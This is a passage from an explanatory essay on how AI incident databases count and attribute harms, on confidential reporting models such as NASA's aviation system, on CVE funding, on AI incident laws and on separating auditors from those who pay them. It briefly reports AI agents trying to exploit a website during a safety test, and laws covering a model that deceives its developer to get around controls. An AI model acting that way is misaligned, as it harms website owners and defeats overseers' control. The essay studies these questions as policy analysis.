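An editor then applies the five admission criteria described earlier. To judge whether AI played a causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A false citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is normally an "issue", the database's term for a hazard that has not yet led to harm. If the citation reaches the court, it becomes an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed the issue category after submissions that failed the criteria had accumulated in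 the review queue.

The editor also checks whether the event already has a record. A second newspaper article, a court sanction or an apology over the same motion becomes another report under Incident 1558, so a heavily covered event still counts once. The rule is looser for coordinated disinformation campaigns, where editors may record the whole campaign and a notable episode within it as separate incidents.

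Next, the editor tags the developer, who built the system, and the deployer, who used it (here, Sullivan & Cromwell). Editors must not guess the developer from a law firm's clients or from which chatbot is most popular. If no source names the tool, the incident is not counted for any AI company.

Words such as "reportedly" mark claims that nobody has admitted or formally established. A list from August 2026 states that Sullivan & Cromwell "Reportedly Filed" the faulty motion, while the version in the October guide states the errors as fact. Whether an entry includes that word may matter more to a company in the news than an extra entry in its total.

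Outside groups can add their own classifications to the AI Incident Database. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had two people classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and random checks, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

A company that disputes a record can submit its own account as a further report. If the company settles a lawsuit without admitting fault, editors still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the record. The guide includes no separate appeal process for named companies, so a complaint goes back to the editors who approved the record.

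### Two editors and a search for sponsors

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes. The database's *About* page lists only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors together and 93 from the next-highest named contributor.

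One editor's research can therefore change the totals noticeably. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and 15 of them concerned Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos had prompted a search through older local coverage. The search filled a gap in the record, but a reader who saw only the totals might think Kosovo had experienced a sudden surge in AI incidents.

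The AIID is short of money, and McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, seeks it mainly from companies that help others manage risk and comply with regulations. A one-year trial, led by the compliance company Trustible, offers sponsors early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". Such sponsors gain when AI incidents look numerous and serious, because frightened companies buy more compliance software. If this incentive influenced the database, it would raise incident counts for all developers without favouring any one of them.

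A sponsor might also want gentler wording about one of its clients. The offer doesn't promise influence over individual records, but "direct input" could include new categories that suit a sponsor's product. A public list of sponsors' requests would help readers tell useful suggestions from self-serving ones.

### The OECD's software and AIAAIC's broader scope

The OECD built its AI incident monitor to inform AI policy, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model filters out irrelevant events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The larger model then classifies the individual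 articles, and the event receives the most common label among them. A third OpenAI model writes the summary and looks for duplicates.

The OECD does not independently verify the news reports, and the software does not always follow the OECD's definitions, under which potential harm makes an event a hazard rather than an incident. In October 2026 the software labelled a robot's injection into a live mouse's brain an incident, although nobody had reported any harm. Its published reasoning cited potential injury to "a person or group (here, the animal)".

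OpenAI's models therefore also help decide whether news about OpenAI and its competitors counts as an incident. The experiments described earlier showed that company names can affect how language models judge a text, but they do not establish that the monitor favours OpenAI. The OECD could test for this by swapping the company names in a few thousand articles and classifying them again.

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it describes itself as independent of government and industry but does not name its funders. On its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites reports of anything "driven by or relating to" these technologies. It says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies where secrecy played a part, so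 a company's refusal to explain an algorithm could qualify even if the algorithm injured nobody.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two editors | OpenAI models | Reviewers of submissions |
| Funding or support | UL's research institute, donations and sponsors | OECD and the McGovern Foundation | Funders not named; some data reserved for Premium members |
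| What qualifies | A specific event in which AI contributed to alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | An incident or controversy related to AI, algorithms or automation |
| Size | Numbering had reached 1828 in November 2026 | About 18,700 incidents and hazards in November 2026 | 905 incidents in May 2024 |

The AIAAIC figure comes from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), which counted 657 in the AI Incident Database on the same day. AIAAIC has grown since. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three databases in September 2026 and found 2,872 incidents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined. The AI Incident Database had fewer than 1,828 records at the time, so AIAAIC probably supplied more than a thousand incidents that the AI Incident Database lacked.

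The same team screened the OECD's records for actual harm and a contribution from AI, and merged duplicates. This left 6,129 incidents that neither of the other databases contained, for a total of 9,001. A journalist could therefore report about 1,800 or 9,000 recorded AI incidents, or nearly 19,000 if they overlooked that the OECD's total includes hazards.

### One theft under three rules

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has two entries dated 30 October 2026 about a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The first is listed as an incident in Singapore, and its summary describes hackers using AI to find weaknesses and launder the money. The second is listed as a hazard in China, based on Elon Musk's warning that AI agents might one day carry out such thefts themselves. This entry attributes the Binance theft to human hackers, with no AI involvement.

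If the theft qualified for the AI Incident Database, all reports of it would belong to one record under the database's rules. An editor would first have to decide whether the theft would have happened in much the same way without AI. If AI found the weakness that let the hackers in, the theft probably qualifies. If AI only helped them move the money afterwards, Binance would have lost the $6.3 billion anyway, though an editor might still record the laundering. The rules normally exclude forecasts such as Musk's warning.

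AIAAIC's wording would probably cover the theft under either account of AI's role, since automated laundering at least relates to automation. The same news could therefore produce two entries at the OECD, one or none in the AI Incident Database, and one at AIAAIC, even if no one favoured a company.

### Press coverage and easy attribution

Companies rarely report their own failures, partly for fear of lawsuits. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the organisations that provide or deploy the AI systems reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Most of the rest reach a database only if somebody else notices the harm and publishes an account of it.

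*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the reports in the AI Incident Database came almost exclusively from English-language media. Sudden events are also more likely to be recorded than slow ones. A robotaxi that hits a cyclist makes the news the same day, while a hiring system that wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty may never attract a reporter.

The OECD often describes trends as shares of media coverage, which can also mislead. If reports about privacy rise from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, their share falls from 20% to 10% even though their number has grown by half.

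Ease of attribution can favour some developers over others. Among the faulty legal documents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, three have titles that name the tool: Claude, ChatGPT and Westlaw CoCounsel. The titles of several others, including the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, name no tool. A developer whose product visibly labels its output will be easier to identify than one whose product leaves no trace, even if both products make the same errors.

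An incident report may also leave the developer unnamed out of caution. Incident 1828 concerns AI agents that tried to exploit Epoch AI's website during a safety test by another company, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, does not name the models or their developers because Epoch AI had not verified which were involved. This protects developers from a false accusation, but it also means that the developer whose model was responsible avoids an entry under its name.

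The OECD's hazard category can penalise developers for being open about risks. Its monitor has an entry for the warning about catastrophic risks in Anthropic's share prospectus, and another for Google's decision to restrict access to Gemini 4 Carbon because of its hacking abilities. A developer that had an equally dangerous model but gave no public warning might have no entry. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude both the warning and the restriction, since neither is an event that caused or nearly caused harm.

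### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose company A has 40 recorded incidents and 400 million users, while company B has 10 incidents and 20 million users. A has four times as many incidents, but B has five times as many per user:

A: 40 / 400 million = 0.1 per million users

B: 10 / 20 million = 0.5 per million users

Even this comparison assumes that the public hears about the same share of each company's failures. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three factors that a raw count mixes together:

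recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share reported

| Share of harms reported | A's true rate per million users | B's true rate per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (100% for both) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10% for A, 50% for B | 1 | 1 |
| 50% for A, 10% for B | 0.2 | 5 |

The last row is more plausible than the middle one if A is the famous company that reporters watch closely. B would then be 25 times as harmful per user, despite having a quarter as many recorded incidents. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure. If B's customers use its system ten times as often as A's customers use theirs, and the public hears about every failure, B has half as many incidents per use as A.

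If the share of incidents that get reported stays constant, comparing two periods can show how the rate of harm has changed, even when that share is unknown. For example, if recorded incidents double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third. But the share may rise after a famous lawsuit because reporters pay more attention, and the dates of incidents are often uncertain. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' financial filings, 865 had no reported starting date, so the researchers used the date in the database.

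Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model found two matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Its estimate of the harm in those records rose from 2 conversations in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the twelve records described individual people, so a few composite records must account for nearly all the increase. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, so a company that publishes such figures can look much worse than competitors that keep theirs private.

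### How often classifiers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who agree on 90% of records when chance alone would produce 50% have a kappa of 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

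Allmendinger and colleagues had two of Anthropic's Claude models classify incidents independently. The models' agreement (kappa) was 0.86 to 0.92 on the provider but only 0.66 to 0.84 on the deployer, so counts of incidents by deployer are less reliable. Both models come from the same company and could share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence of neutrality. Agreement with a human on 100 incidents was more reassuring, at 0.92, but a sample that small could miss a shared preference for one developer.

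*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, found a kappa of 0.76 between two human annotators. A language model agreed with them slightly more closely, at 0.84 and 0.88. In the category for protections against conflicts of interest, however, the kappa between the two people was only 0.17. Kappa can be this low even when annotators rarely disagree. If a label is so rare that chance produces 94% agreement, people who agree 95% of the time still have a kappa of 0.17. But counts of such rare labels can depend heavily on who assigned them.

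### Flooding, suppression and spin

A company could damage a competitor's record in the AI Incident Database without submitting anything false. It could search local newspapers and court files for every incident involving the competitor and submit them all. Each might deserve inclusion, but the competitor would look worse than companies whose incidents nobody had searched for. Editors could counter this by searching equally hard for incidents involving similar companies.

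Submitting many articles about one event would achieve less, because they would all join the same record. The OECD's monitor is more vulnerable to repeat coverage, because its software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so news of a lawsuit two weeks after an accident could cause the accident to be counted twice, even if nobody intended it.

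Companies can suppress information about an incident most easily before it is published, for instance by settling confidentially or refusing to say which model a customer used. They can also influence how an incident is recorded through the press. The OECD's software writes each summary from three articles, chosen by their outlets' national rankings, so a company that can get its version into leading newspapers has an advantage over a victim who spoke only to a local one.

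Studies of these databases have mostly measured uneven coverage rather than deliberate manipulation, which could be hard to recognise. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident. The records would look much the same whether that contributor was a dedicated volunteer or someone with a grudge.

### Can a record of harm be neutral?

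A database that records only harm is biased against AI if someone uses it to decide whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. If a robotaxi hits one pedestrian and avoids ten collisions that a human driver would have caused, the database records only the accident, so it lacks the evidence needed for that comparison.

This criticism is weaker as a charge of favouritism between companies. A register of plane crashes can treat two manufacturers alike without listing their safe landings. Neutrality in this sense requires a stated purpose and an inclusion rule that editors apply equally to every company. The AI Incident Database exists to help people avoid repeating failures, and Atherton and McGregor warn against using its counts as comparative safety rates.

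The AI Incident Database calls its inclusion criteria "adaptive", and its guide lets editors depart from them where strict application would make a record less accurate or less fair. Some flexibility is sensible, because nobody could have written rules for AI agents in 2018. But changes to the criteria can treat companies unequally if editors don't apply them to old records. Suppose a new rule excludes a type of minor error that used to qualify. A company that made 20 such errors last year would still have 20 incidents on record, while a newcomer that makes 20 next year would have none.

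The guide now has a version number and a date, so a researcher can check which rules applied when an editor accepted an incident. To compare the two companies fairly, the researcher would also have to apply the same version to both sets of errors. The guide calls for planned reviews of old records but does not require editors to update every record.

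## Incident reporting through a protected intermediary

Companies often know about their AI systems' failures before journalists do, but they rarely share them with public databases. McGregor, who hoped companies would contribute to the AI Incident Database, blames the law. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, so a company's frank internal account of how its chatbot harmed someone can become evidence against it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar cases awaited the outcome.

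Fear of liability discourages reporting in other industries too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews nine of them, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. It cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

A voluntary public database penalises candour by making the most candid company look the worst. Suppose companies A and B have equally many users and each had 100 harmful failures last year, of which journalists found 5. A submits its other 95 to the database and B submits nothing, so A has 100 entries and B has 5. The editors treated both companies alike, so the database passes the name-swap test, but a reader would think A was twenty times as dangerous. If each submission also adds $100,000 to A's expected legal costs, those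 costs rise by $9.5 million. Meanwhile, B can read A's entries for free and use them to fix its own product. A would probably submit nothing the following year.

A protected intermediary could remove much of this penalty by collecting reports, removing the names and publishing the lessons. American aviation has had one since 1976.

### How NASA handles a pilot's mistake

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

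The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The FAA agreed to pay, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. (A diagram in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows NASA contributing funds as well.) The briefing describes how a report moves through the system:

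1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an unsafe event on a form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing danger, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. The analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
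4. NASA deletes the identifying details and returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the person filed a report.
5. The finished record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The stamped strip can protect a pilot's licence. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The violation also must not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports and says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

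The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports, with names, to the FAA and either accident investigators or the Justice Department, so a pilot cannot escape responsibility for a crash by reporting it.

NASA bars its analysts from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. Many of them are retired pilots or air traffic controllers, so the rule, like the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist, covers only current employment.

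The FAA also has a conflict of interest as the payer, because it runs most of the air traffic control that pilots complain about. NASA's record is fairly reassuring. Of the 1,556 alerts it issued from 2014 to 2023, 296 (19%) concerned air traffic control procedures, operations or equipment. Organisations often act on the alerts, although NASA cannot order them to. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

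Copying the FAA's waiver would not address AI companies' main fear, which is lawsuits. The waiver binds only the regulator, so an injured passenger can still sue. Plaintiffs cannot get the original report from NASA once NASA has destroyed it, but destroying it does not protect the airline's own records. An AI company that reported to a similar body would still have its own internal account, and legislators would have to decide whether a court could see it. One compromise would protect the report but leave the system's logs and the staff's testimony available to plaintiffs. The FAA already works this way, ignoring the pilot's report but remaining free to act on the same facts if it learns them elsewhere.

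### What 2.3 million reports cannot measure

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It received 8,846 reports in February 2026. These numbers are large for a voluntary system, but they are a poor measure of how safe flying is.

Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic grounded much of the traffic rather than because flying became safer. The count also depends on who habitually reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the February 2026 reports and mechanics sent 3%, but those shares are weak evidence of whether cockpits or maintenance hangars are more dangerous. The waiver probably also skews the sample towards mistakes that the reporter expects the FAA to notice.

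The public database contains only the reports that NASA's analysts select for further study, and NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify them. The records are useful for discovering that a chart confuses pilots, but they cannot show how often it does. Because NASA deletes the identities of everyone involved, passengers cannot use the database to compare airlines.

The model has also failed to spread to railways, even with NASA in charge. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined a similar system for reporting near misses, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI may resemble the railways more than the airlines. The leading developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

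### CVE: how one payer nearly ended a shared list

A government that funds an intermediary can close it by withdrawing the money, without interfering in any record. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list came within hours of losing its government funding. The list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that security scanners, software companies' patch notes and government warnings can all refer to the same flaw. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the numbers and write the records. According to the CVE Program's contact page, the non-profit MITRE acts as secretariat and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the work.

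Many numbering authorities are software companies that number the flaws in their own products. A company that describes ten flaws under one number will seem to have had only one. It may do so only to save work, but its products still look safer than those of a rival that follows the rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a plan in September to require a separate number for each flaw, with penalties that could end in removal from the programme. Employees of Microsoft, Broadcom and other software companies sit on the board that discussed the plan.

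On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its federal funding for the CVE program would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* gives the contract's value as $57.8 million, with options running to March 2026.

Some of CVE's board members responded by announcing a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the list. They had been preparing for about a year. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) quotes their aim of "eliminating a single point of failure". CISA later argued that it should lead the programme, because private organisations have conflicts of interest and put shareholders before national security. The Record quotes CISA's worry that such organisations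 might play down flaws to avoid economic or reputational harm.

CISA's point about software companies is fair, although the foundation is a non-profit. But government money had just proved unreliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* suggests sharing the cost among several governments, so that no single government could close the list by missing a payment.

By late 2026 the CVE program was no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding, but it still depended on CISA. A March 2026 CSO Online article, which longform.social reposted, reported that the funding had become a core item in CISA's budget. The terms were unclear even to CVE's board, and one insider called the arrangement "a mystery contract with a mystery number". runZero, a security company, still describes the funding as year-to-year.

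Two members of Congress proposed writing the programme into law and placing it under a 15-member board with seats for government agencies, industry, researchers and foreign governments. Government Executive (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee did not select the proposal for a vote. runZero points out that the proposal would have put a largely self-governing effort directly under US government control.

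In September CISA published its own plan for better governance and more accurate records. Starks (2026) found experts sceptical in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to judge any improvement. The CVE programme's workload is growing quickly as AI helps researchers find flaws. It had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September and expected 96,000 by the end of the year, according to O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*.

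### When the record names the manufacturer

Unlike NASA, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission names manufacturers in its public database of consumer reports about dangerous products. McGregor describes the Commission's authority to collect and distribute such data as hard-won and still contested. In 2011 one manufacturer sued under a pseudonym to keep a single report out of the database. A federal judge blocked publication, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled that the company could keep neither its name nor the court record secret.

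Manufacturers can reasonably object to false reports, since an accusation that names them can reduce their sales before anybody checks it. NASA can publish unverified reports with little risk because the reports name nobody. An AI database that named companies would have to check each report, mark it as an allegation, or expect similar lawsuits.

McGregor concludes from this that governments should begin with AI security incidents and extend the system to other harms later, because they already collect data on security flaws with little opposition. A law limited to security incidents would be easier to pass, but it would leave out many of the failures that hurt ordinary users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot that nobody has hacked.

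### Where people can report AI failures

AI has no equivalent of NASA's system, but several laws and proposals cover parts of its work.

Developers' terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so an outside researcher who reports a flaw in an AI model may be admitting to a breach. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel ask developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. They also propose that researchers send a standard report to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward it to every affected company and, after a delay, inform the public.

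Forwarding reports matters for neutrality because different models often share flaws. If a researcher tells only OpenAI about a flaw that also affects Google's and Anthropic's models, OpenAI can repair its model first and look safer than its rivals. A center that warned all three on the same day would remove that advantage. Staff from 24 organisations helped write the underlying paper, and some of those organisations have a commercial interest in the idea. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, for example, run platforms for receiving such reports.

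The statutes instead require companies to report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the statutes' definitions. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents.

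| Route | Who receives reports | What becomes public | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw reports (proposal) | A Disclosure Coordination Center, then affected companies and agencies | The flaw, after a delay | Anonymity, and developers' promises not to sue |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 | Exemption from public-records requests; safeguards for employees who blow the whistle |
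| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by that office | No waiver of penalties |
| EU AI Act | National authorities, or the EU AI Office for the most powerful general-purpose models | No public register of incidents | Confidential handling of trade secrets, but no waiver of penalties |
| H.R. 9333 (bill) | A federal scheme still to be designed | Not settled | Not settled |

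H.R. 9333, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "adverse event" and begin with voluntary steps towards federal reporting. McGregor expects a hard political fight over the bill's terms and thresholds.

All three statutes concentrate on severe events. California's definition includes one kind of incident that need not have hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU's definition requires actual harm. Most incidents that a safety researcher could learn from therefore fall outside the mandates. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

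A legal duty to report does not fully remove the penalty for candour either, because a developer that monitors its models closely will catch more deception, and have more to report, than one that hardly looks. Companies can also exploit vague wording. When American regulators asked carmakers for documents about safety defects, some denied that the problems were safety-related, and one later recalled its cars over the issues the regulators had identified.

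### What confidentiality costs the public

California's yearly summary protects companies from the unfair comparison between A and B, but it also prevents fair comparisons. Suppose company C has ten times as many harmful failures per user as its competitors and reports every one. The state would know, but a hospital choosing between C and a safer competitor would see only an industry-wide total.

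Names are also harder to hide in AI than in aviation. A report about a Boeing 737 could come from any of thousands of pilots, but if only one company released a model with a certain feature that month, the feature and the date identify the company. As a partial solution, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. That would protect the reporter, but investigators would lose the details that make NASA's records valuable. A category such as "misunderstood instruction" would not have shown other pilots which approach to Dulles was dangerous.

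*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing different details with different readers. Governments would receive commercially sensitive information about how developers build their models. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute reports of their own, but not to the public. Requiring contributions would stop developers from learning from others' reports while submitting none. Someone would still have to judge whether each contribution was adequate, because otherwise a developer could qualify by reporting one trivial failure.

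Confidentiality also makes favouritism by the intermediary hard to detect. If its analysts sent out warnings about small developers' failures but withheld those about a large one, outsiders would see only records without names. An auditor could check for this by comparing the original reports with the published ones, but not if the intermediary had destroyed the originals, as NASA does to protect its reporters.

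### Separate systems for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim find that a single reporting system rarely both helps an industry learn from its failures and holds companies responsible for them. Pilots will not describe their mistakes candidly to someone who may fine them, and a regulator that promises never to punish anyone cannot deter recklessness. Wei and Heim's review suggests separate systems for the two purposes, with nearly opposite designs.

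| Design choice | To learn from failures | To hold companies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A body with no power to punish | A regulator |
| Which events | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Usually not | Yes, with penalties for silence |
| Who knows the reporter's name | Nobody, or only the intermediary | The regulator, and sometimes the public |
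| What follows a report | Warnings and shared lessons | Investigation, correction or punishment |

Some evidence supports each design. NASA's alerts support the one in the left-hand column. For the one in the right-hand column, Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The laws' wording also mattered. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts that included the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

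The three statutes belong mostly in the right-hand column, although California's promise of anonymity in public reports belongs in the left. Nothing comparable yet covers near misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering credit for good faith or protection from liability to companies that disclose them. This is easier to justify than protection for serious harm, because a near miss leaves no injured person who needs the evidence in court.

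Compulsory reporting to a regulator and confidential reporting to an intermediary can exist side by side. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that European aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with removal of names and non-punitive treatment, and suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act. For AI, the law would have to specify in advance which failures go to the regulator and which go to the confidential body. If a company could choose after each failure, it would have a strong incentive to send its worst ones to the confidential body, where the public could not connect them to its name.

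## Funding that separates the payer from the evaluator

The FAA pays for aviation's confidential reporting system, but NASA runs it. AI evaluation could use a similar separation, in which developers supply the money and a third body chooses the evaluator. The evaluator would then have less reason to please the developer, which could neither hire nor dismiss it. S&P's ratings rose after bond issuers began to pay for them. A field experiment in India tested roughly the opposite change by no longer letting factories choose or pay their auditors.

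### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

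The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these private audits. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
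3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, which allowed a direct comparison.

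| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so the new rules had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

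Plants also polluted less under the new rules, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator acted mainly against extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, so an honest AI evaluation may achieve little if a bad result has no consequences.

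Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so it is impossible to tell how much each part contributed to the improvement. Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it began in the second year. Reported pollution then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this is a comparison over time, not a randomised test. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could collect a higher fee without reporting accurately if nobody re-checked their work. Re-checks alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. These results therefore give no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports from an AI scheme that copied only the random assignment.

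The experiment was also easier than AI evaluation in two ways. First, the central pool contained money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies can influence a pool they finance. Second, another technician could return to the same chimney and take the same reading. Outsiders can repeat many AI tests while the model remains available, but it is harder to re-check a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating one in five assessments of that size would add an average of more than five person-weeks of work per assessment.

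The package seems to have been worth its cost in Gujarat, where the researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. But they followed the plants for only two years, and they warn that the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### The rating board that the SEC never created

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment, a similar reform of credit ratings. A board supervised by the SEC would have chosen the agency that gave each structured product, such as a CDO, its first rating. Investors' representatives would have held a majority on the board. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more from agencies it preferred, but it could not have avoided the assigned agency's rating.

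House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study. Congress told the SEC to examine the idea and then create an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it never wrote a rule to create the system.

Supporters argued that an agency would stop inflating ratings if issuers could not take their business elsewhere, and that smaller agencies could get work without having to win over issuers. Opponents replied that guaranteed work would weaken the incentive to do it well. The board would also have had to judge which agencies were accurate, although defaults can take years to appear. Investors might also have mistaken an assigned rating for a government endorsement.

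The Gujarat results, published after the SEC's study, partly address the objection about guaranteed work, because re-checks and pay for accuracy gave assigned auditors a reason to be careful. They do not help with the problem of judging accuracy, because re-checking a bond rating, or many judgements about AI safety, would only produce another opinion.

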